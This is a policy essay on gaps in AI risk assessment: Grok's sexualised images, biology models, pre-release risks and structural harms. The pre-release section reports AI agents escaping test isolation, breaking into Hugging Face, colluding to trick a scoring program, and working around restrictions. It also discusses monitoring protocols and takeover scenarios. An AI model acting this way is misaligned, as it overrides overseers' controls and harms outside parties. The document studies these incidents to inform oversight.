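OpenAI could investigate the question better than anyone else because it can give different users different versions of a model and compare what happens, but it would need far more people than a small A/B test includes. If 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania, a test needs about 34,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 2.4 million in each group for the same chance of detecting a rise of one tenth. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a rise of one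 tenth would have meant about 35,000 more people showing these signs each week. A change far too small to detect in a small A/B test can therefore affect more people than OpenAI's severity floor requires, although most of them would not die or suffer a grave injury.

### How many sexualised images Grok made

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok, including photographs that other people had posted. Many used it to undress women in pictures or put them in sexual poses, and Grok often posted the result publicly under the original photograph.

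The most widely cited estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that CCDH put the total at about three million, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH examined a sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in eleven days, so its figure for children is extrapolated from about a hundred images. Because of sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the researchers judged every age correctly.

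CCDH's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and the group did not check who had consented or what the original photographs looked like. Some of the three million images may show adults who edited their own pictures, or people who do not exist. The automatically generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident monitor entry, describes all of them as non-consensual, which the evidence does not establish. *The New York Times* used a narrower count and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two estimates differ mainly in definition and period, but both show that the harm was very large.

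X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and said a few days later that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

### What xAI and the AI Act had covered

xAI had published its risk management framework, which dealt only with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, four months before the feature appeared. The company's rules for users already prohibited sexualising children and making pornographic images of real people. xAI had therefore named the harm and forbidden it, much as OpenAI had forbidden sycophancy, but its framework did not require anyone to test how easily Grok would produce such images.

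xAI's framework had no category for sexual deepfakes, so it would have excluded them even if their harm had exceeded its severity floor. The harm could plausibly exceed that floor if someone added up the cases. In January 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue for at least $150,000, and at that rate about 6,700 successful claims would cost $1 billion.

The AI Act did little to fill the gap at the time. None of its eight prohibited practices covered sexualised images, and its list of high-risk uses did not include photo editing. The duty to label deepfakes did not yet apply, and a label would hardly have helped, since a picture can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake.

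The rules for general-purpose models did apply, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. The Code lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among its examples of other risks that providers should consider. But xAI could decide that these risks were not systemic, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules.

### How regulators and legislators responded

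European regulators turned to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms such as X to assess the risk that their services spread illegal content, and to do so before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this for Grok. The platform was a more useful unit of analysis than the model here, because a model that can edit photographs becomes far more harmful when anyone can use it on a stranger's picture and show the result to that person's followers.

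Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It could examine images that people shared on X, but it said the Act did not cover every chatbot, and it did not investigate xAI over the separate Grok service. So the same image could fall inside or outside Ofcom's powers depending on where someone made it. Parliament had made it an offence in 2025 to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but the government brought the offence into force only in February 2026, after the scandal. The government also promised to ban tools designed to undress people.

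California's attorney general began an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing the images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 had already made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but its requirement that platforms remove them within 48 hours of a complaint did not take effect until May 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok within two weeks of the feature's release.

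The EU's new prohibition took longer, and began to apply eleven months after X introduced the feature. It was not in the Commission's proposal for the digital omnibus, which predated the scandal, and legislators added it afterwards. Because the ban does not depend on purpose alone, a company should not be able to avoid it by advertising its product as a general image editor. A ban based only on intended purpose would have covered specialised "nudify" apps but not Grok. It is too early to know how strictly regulators will enforce the ban, and it does not require anyone to look for other harms missing from the list.

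### Who saw these harms earlier

Researchers had described emotional dependence on companion apps years before the ChatGPT update. In 2022 Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published an analysis of 582 online posts about Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. Some users felt responsible for the chatbot's supposed needs and stayed even when the relationship hurt them. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people.

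In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. His hypothesis had no documented cases behind it, so it would have been unreasonable to expect OpenAI to stop a release because of it, but it gave the company something specific to test. By then the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from any kind of AI, included the case of a Belgian man who had killed himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. The database set no minimum severity, so one death was enough for an entry, but a single entry could not show whether the chatbot was to blame.

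OpenAI could also have used existing tests for sycophancy. Georgetown Law points to public sets of test questions and to a 2023 Anthropic study, which found that systems trained to predict human preferences often favoured convincing flattery over the truth. Many of those questions concern facts and political opinions, so a model might have passed them and still encouraged someone's delusions, but they would have been an easy first check.

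OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, after testers used language that suggested a bond with the model. The company recommended further study but set no limit. In its post-mortem, it said that people had used ChatGPT less for deeply personal advice a year earlier. That reasonably explains some of the delay, but OpenAI's joint study with MIT had appeared a month before the update.

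The warnings about sexualised images were stronger because the harm had already happened many times. In 2019 the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic and made without consent. In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-safety group, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one forum for child abuse material. In January 2024 fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X itself, where one post received tens of millions of views before the platform removed it.

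In April 2024 ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Stability AI, agreed to child-safety principles drawn up by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which called on them to test their models for this kind of abuse before release. xAI was not among them. In August 2025, after xAI introduced a "spicy" setting for Grok's image and video generator, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked federal and state authorities to investigate. They warned that people would use it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Four months later, X let users do this under anyone's photograph.

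## Specialised biology models outside general-purpose rules

Company safety frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice treat biological weapons as one of the gravest risks from AI, but they assess this risk mainly in general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Biologists also use more than a thousand specialised models trained on proteins, DNA or small molecules instead of ordinary text. A few of these could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and hardly any rules require their developers to check for this. Harms from ChatGPT and Grok have already appeared, but no publicly known attack has involved a specialised biology model, so the case for covering these models rests on what they might do.

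### What a biology model does

A protein model learns from proteins much as a language model learns which words tend to go together. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. After training on millions of these strings, a model can predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein with a desired property. Other models work with the four letters of DNA.

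*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives examples of specialised biology models. With one kind, a scientist chooses the spot on a protein where a drug should attach, and the model proposes a molecule that fits. Another kind uses a virus's genetic sequence to predict how easily the virus will spread or whether it will resist drugs. Health officials could use this prediction to decide which new variant needs a vaccine first, but someone who wanted a more dangerous virus could use it too.

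Universities make most of the published biology models, according to Epoch AI, while a few large companies make the leading language models. About 58% of the biology models in the survey come with public code for running them.

### Why the rules mostly miss them

A company's safety framework covers only its own models, and the universities that make most biology models have never promised to write one. The usual safeguards also suit these models poorly. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from RAND Europe, points out that existing frameworks were made for language models and rely on measures such as content filters and refusals. A chatbot can refuse a request because the wording often reveals what the user wants, but a protein model takes in one string of letters and returns another, and neither necessarily shows the user's purpose.

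In the EU, the duty to assess biological risks applies only to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A model that generates only DNA sequences lacks this ability, even if it can do many biological tasks. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include designing proteins or genomes, and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

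Even the largest biology models fall below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At six operations per parameter for each letter, that comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the threshold.

### The American exception

Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold for biology models. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models, including the models' protection against theft and their results in red-team tests. The general threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was a thousandth of that, 10²³ (Federal Register, 2023). Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 22.

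The exception was narrower than it looks from these numbers. The duty to report on models applied to "companies", while the next clause, on large computing clusters, also named individuals and other organisations, so a university could have argued that it did not have to report its models. The order also defined the models it covered as trained on "broad data", with a wide range of applications and at least tens of billions of parameters. That describes a chatbot better than it describes most protein models. The separate threshold shows that the drafters wanted to include some biology models, but they did not adjust the definition to match.

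Computation is also a poor guide to how dangerous a biology model is. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls it an open question how well computation predicts these models' capabilities and risks. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the amount and quality of the data. Most of the models in its survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Training one with 3 billion parameters on a trillion letters would take about 1.8 × 10²² operations, so it would fall well short of even the lower threshold regardless of what it had learned about viruses.

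The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc released Evo 2. No later federal rule appears to set a separate threshold for biology models. California's SB 53 does not set one either, and it applies only to models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order had also started federal work on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and that work has a stronger successor.

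### How few models have safeguards

Epoch AI has surveyed the field twice, both times with funding from Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics. Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any safeguard, such as leaving dangerous data out of the training set or limiting who could use the model. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards. A threshold based on computation would therefore have applied first to some developers who were already taking precautions.

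For the second survey, Epoch AI searched three academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. It used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details from the rest. This identified 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% had a documented safeguard. The total includes general-purpose language models, so this percentage overstates how common safeguards are in the field. The table converts Epoch AI's percentages into numbers of models.

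| | Leading language models (22) | All other models (1,174) |
|---|---|---|
| Any safeguard | 21 | 17 |
| Risk assessment before release | 18 | 12 |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | 19 | 9 |

About 95% of the leading language models had a safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the others. The true share for the others may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI's staff checked every entry in which the software had found a safeguard, but they examined only 72 prominent models fully by hand, so the count could easily have left out safeguards that the software missed. Developers may also have taken precautions without describing them in a paper. But only a great many such omissions could explain a gap this wide.

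The two surveys don't show whether the situation is improving, because the first concentrated on important recent models and the second also included obscure ones. Epoch AI also didn't judge whether the safeguards work. If a developer leaves certain data out of training but publishes the model, others may be able to restore the missing ability with further training.

Many biology models do things like predicting whether a drug candidate will bind to its target, and may need no safeguard against weapons use. The 98.6% figure therefore doesn't show how many models are dangerously unprotected, which depends on which of them could cause serious harm.

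### RAND's index of the riskier tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed specialised biology tools in their 2025 Global Risk Index. According to Zakaria, they identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries, narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier, and chose 57 for detailed assessment. They scored each of the 57 on the abilities someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was.

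RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 AI biological tools "Red", the level of highest concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, were open source, and developers can't take back a tool once they have released it openly.

The assessors picked the 57 tools because they were advanced and varied, so the 23% rated red (13 tools) can't be applied to the whole field. The share among ordinary tools is probably much lower. A red rating is a reason to investigate further, since the project recommended urgent testing of the priority tools. Still, the index is more useful to a regulator than a computing threshold, because it is based on what a tool does. If there are only dozens of dangerous tools, a rule aimed at them could leave most academic biology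 unaffected.

The index assigns these tools risk levels, which makes the possible harm visible, but nobody has to act on a red rating. The index also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which is meant to find and assess new tools continuously. It will publish summaries and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government users. Developers will be able to enter the features of a planned model and get an estimate of its risk, but the estimate will not certify that the model is safe.

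### Does the danger depend on experts and laboratories?

One objection to regulating these models is that only experts can do much with them. A sequence or a score means little to someone without training in biology, and a design on a computer still has to work in a living organism. Executive Order 14110 commissioned a study from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found that AI models still had limited accuracy in predicting how a pathogen causes disease.

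Later in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Both sides can cite this result. AI had designed working viruses, though simple ones that are harmless to people. But only 16 of about 300 designs worked, and finding them took experienced scientists with a good laboratory.

GovAI's concern is that some tools could make the worst possible attack worse, rather than make attacks easier for beginners. The need for expertise doesn't fully answer this concern, because experts could use such tools. How much this matters depends on how many capable people would want to cause a pandemic. That number is presumably very small, but no one has a good way to estimate it.

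Running the tools also requires less and less expertise. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can turn a researcher's general instructions into working biology software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry group, considers whether these agents could reduce the skill that specialised tools require. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), a first assessment of the question for RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues recommend targeted testing of what agents can design.

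Two assessments can both be correct and still not cover a language model operating a protein model. One team tests the language model alone and finds that it designs proteins badly, while another examines the protein model and finds that a beginner could not operate it.

An agent that runs software still can't give a beginner manual skill or years of laboratory practice. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that AI companies' published tests do not provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It adds that the tests can reveal only a limited amount, and that Anthropic was still largely justified in taking extra precautions.

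Restrictions also have drawbacks. According to NTI, interviews suggest that language model safeguards often block legitimate biological work. In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including protection for biological tools and data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that the same tools and data contribute to some of today's most exciting medical advances.

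### Screening orders for DNA

Anyone who wants to turn a digital design into an organism needs physical DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialised companies. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes how members of an industry consortium already check both the sequence and the customer. These checks apply whichever AI model produced the design, and even if no AI was involved. Supervising the companies that sell DNA is also more practical than tracking software developers in 76 countries.

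Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA an excellent point of control. By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. Their targets imply that screening is still far from universal.

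The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, replacing the 2024 framework, which grew out of Executive Order 14110. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must use NIST-verified screening software, check their customers and report suspicious orders. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

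The federal government dropped its reporting rule for biology models and strengthened its control over the material needed to use the models' designs. If laboratory work is the bottleneck, this was a sensible exchange. But the new policy's boundary depends on who funds the research, so it excludes private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend the requirement. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could also spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

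Screening also can't entirely replace assessment of the models. Zakaria cites Microsoft researchers who found that some AI-designed sequences could get past the software DNA companies were using, which led to better detection methods. Under the new policy, NIST will test the screening software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences, "subject to the availability of funding". To do this well, its staff will need to know what the newest biology models can design.

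## Risks that arise before a model is released

Most rules for AI models take full effect when a developer releases one. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and often let its own staff use it for weeks, and the model can do damage at any of these stages. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without waiting for instructions, when the agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack, so an assessment tied to its release would never have taken place.

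### Early calls to assess models sooner

Testing before release suits cars, toys and medicines because they mainly endanger customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that powerful AI is different because it can endanger the public before release. Thieves could steal the model, employees could secretly misuse it, or an agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it. Theft is the hardest of these to reverse, and switching off a public service doesn't remove the risk, since a trained model is worth stealing even when nobody is using it.

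METR wanted companies to forecast what their next models could do, and to test for dangerous abilities before staff used a model widely. It still thought tests before release would probably be necessary. A month later, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommended doing risk management work before the final training run, when that work is less of a burden.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) called the governance of AI used inside the leading companies a "critical blind spot". Companies will be the first to use the most advanced systems, so regulators and the public may learn of a dangerous ability long after the developer's staff have started working with it.

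The companies had partly addressed the subject. METR's *Common elements* (2025), a comparison of their safety policies published that March, lists "during training" among the times when a policy may require tests. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, dated two days before Apollo's report, covered some agents that only its own staff would use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, on isolated computers. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that protect its public products, because refusals would have kept the test from measuring how well the models could hack.

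Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, 93% came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and looked for help elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, which they thought might hold solutions.

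METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other and 700 joined the attack. They most often joined to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Most already had the answers they needed but expected the program to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

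The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and accessed some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

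The investigation also had narrow boundaries. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI without payment, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period left out the warning signs of May and June. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

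There is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but the explanation of why nobody stopped them comes mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI's account is fairly credible where it admits mistakes, because the company had little to gain by inventing them.

### Was the boundary at fault?

OpenAI's 2025 framework applied to "significant agents deployed only internally" if they were much more capable than earlier systems. If a model reached the High threshold for hacking, OpenAI had to have security controls during development. Before deploying the model internally on a large scale, OpenAI also needed safeguards against it acting on its own initiative. The framework required full safeguards throughout development only at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical.

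OpenAI had described this kind of danger in its 2025 framework. It warned that a model skilled at hacking and able to work alone for long periods might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

The framework still had gaps. It was written for deployments, and it is unclear whether a test counts as one. Based on its behavior, the July model had probably reached the High threshold, but OpenAI could have argued that even a thousand agents taking a test were not a "large-scale internal deployment". The framework also treated tests as a way to learn about danger and had no separate step for assessing what harm a test might do. It required testing models that almost never refuse, which makes the tests more dangerous. A break-in at one company also falls far below OpenAI's severity floor.

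These gaps do not explain everything. OpenAI's staff and security systems noticed signs of trouble well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled July's security incident |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
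| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and informed Hugging Face the next day |

The framework did not prevent the staff from stopping the test on 27 June. They had received an alert and correctly identified its source. They may have found the alert less alarming because hacking is expected in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

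The lack of monitoring had more to do with the boundary OpenAI had chosen. The company had concentrated its monitoring on models its staff were using and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It did not monitor every test and training run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped and so was not monitoring it, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

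OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. This is the best evidence against drawing the boundary at release, because the company already had a suitable safeguard but used it only after release. However, if the guardrail had only raised an alarm, somebody would still have had to act on it, and the alarm of 27 June did not lead anyone to stop the test.

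METR's 2025 essay correctly warned that agents could cause harm during testing and internal use, but its examples were sabotage, escape and recruiting human supporters, whereas the July agents were mainly trying to pass a test. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) came closer to describing their behavior. It found that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

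### What tests and internal use revealed elsewhere

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

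In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", although the tip had been marked as spam. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025. A model can pass its release assessment and still cause trouble when its developer later puts it in a new test, so developers need to assess the test as well as the model.

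Responsibility for testing can also be divided between a developer and an outside company, so a developer that assesses only its own procedures could miss a mistake by its tester. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

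Internal use can still be a good way to find problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's tests missed some unwanted behaviour that appeared when a limited number of staff began using the model under supervision. The model once published results on a public website, even though OpenAI had told it to share them only on the company's internal messaging service.

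OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When it recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But the company tried only a small set of situations, and a model may not misbehave again in a rerun. Still, if OpenAI had banned internal use until every test was complete, these failures would have stayed hidden until release, when they would have affected many more people.

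### What OpenAI has changed

By August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the July attack. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

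The new system soon faced a real incident when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. The response was much faster than in July, when eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that exposed them, but it took longer than the August rule allows if this was one of the most serious alerts. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

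In November, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. Before employees can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and is easy to monitor. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control does not shorten the time people take to give the order, which may have caused most of the delay in September.

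OpenAI now says that research may need stricter controls than a public product, because the models have not finished their safety training and take too many actions during training for people to check each one. Researchers may also run far more agents together than a customer would. 日本時事新聞 mentions a group of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

OpenAI also said in September that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, it announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin assessments inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two early critics of the release boundary will therefore be able to examine what happens before release. How much they find will depend partly on whether OpenAI lets them study its safeguards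 and earlier warnings, which it excluded from the July investigation.

### Research and internal use in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. The Act does cover tests under real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep its July test isolated. Under the Act's recitals, a model used only for a company's internal processes should not count as on the market, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

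The Code of Practice partly makes up for this exemption. Signatories should assess models with systemic risk throughout their life, with lighter tests at chosen points during development. This helps when a company intends to sell the model, but it is much less clear that a research model that will never be sold has to be assessed at all. In the July case, the Act would most clearly have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming OpenAI was already selling it in the EU, but Greenblatt's evidence suggests that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

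California's SB 53 explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it handles catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public has no right to see these summaries. OpenAI reflects this duty in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers internally used models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model evading oversight.

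SB 53 might still not have covered the break-in. The law does not define internal use, so a company could argue that a test does not count as internal use. The damage was also far below the law's severity threshold.

Developers must report certain incidents within 15 days even if nobody is hurt. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the incident under this rule.

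Lawmakers have good reasons to exempt most research. A student who trains a small model poses little danger, and a developer cannot fully test a model that does not exist yet. SB 53 avoids burdening such research by applying its internal-use duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. The EU could similarly narrow its exemption so that the most capable models need an assessment before large tests or widespread internal use, even if their developers never planned to sell them.

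## Harms that no single model or use causes

Some harms come from many AI systems and many people together, and nobody can find these harms by examining any one system or person. An assessment of a single model therefore misses them, even if it covers everything from the model's first training run to its last customer.

In 2019 most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third kind, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the conditions in which people compete, so that even careful people make harmful choices. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped to start the First World War, though historians still argue about how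 much the railways mattered. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country to find another's hidden missile submarines. The second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system controlled a weapon.

A more ordinary case shows how results can get worse even when everyone behaves acceptably. Suppose 1,000 people want 100 jobs. Each applies for ten, so every employer gets 100 applications and has time to read them. Then everyone starts using an AI writing assistant to apply for all 100 jobs. Every employer now gets 1,000 applications and buys software to discard most of them, so most letters go unread and there are no more jobs than before. Anyone who went back to ten applications would have about a tenth of the others' chances. An assessor who tested the writing assistant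 would find truthful, polite letters. The EU's AI Act would class the filtering software as high-risk, but that software could also pass its assessment.

Competition can also contribute to what looks like an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look worse than its rivals. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same competitive pressure.

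### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
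3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where it already pays to do things that are bad for people, AI may do them more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

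Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and a government funded by their taxes has good reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to respond less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Sharing out that money would protect people's incomes, but it would also make them dependent on the state just as the state stopped relying on their taxes.

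Competition can cause harm even when nobody behaves badly. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to faster competitors, which pushes them to hand more decisions to AI systems. Because each system may do exactly what its owner asks, testing whether a model follows instructions would not reveal the harm.

### The argument for accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. The accumulative argument has four steps:

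1. AI causes many limited harms, such as manipulation, security breaches, intrusive surveillance and lost jobs.
2. These harms reinforce each other and make institutions less able to recover from shocks.
3. Beyond some threshold, a shock that society could once have absorbed spreads from one system to the next.
4. The resulting collapse could be impossible to reverse.

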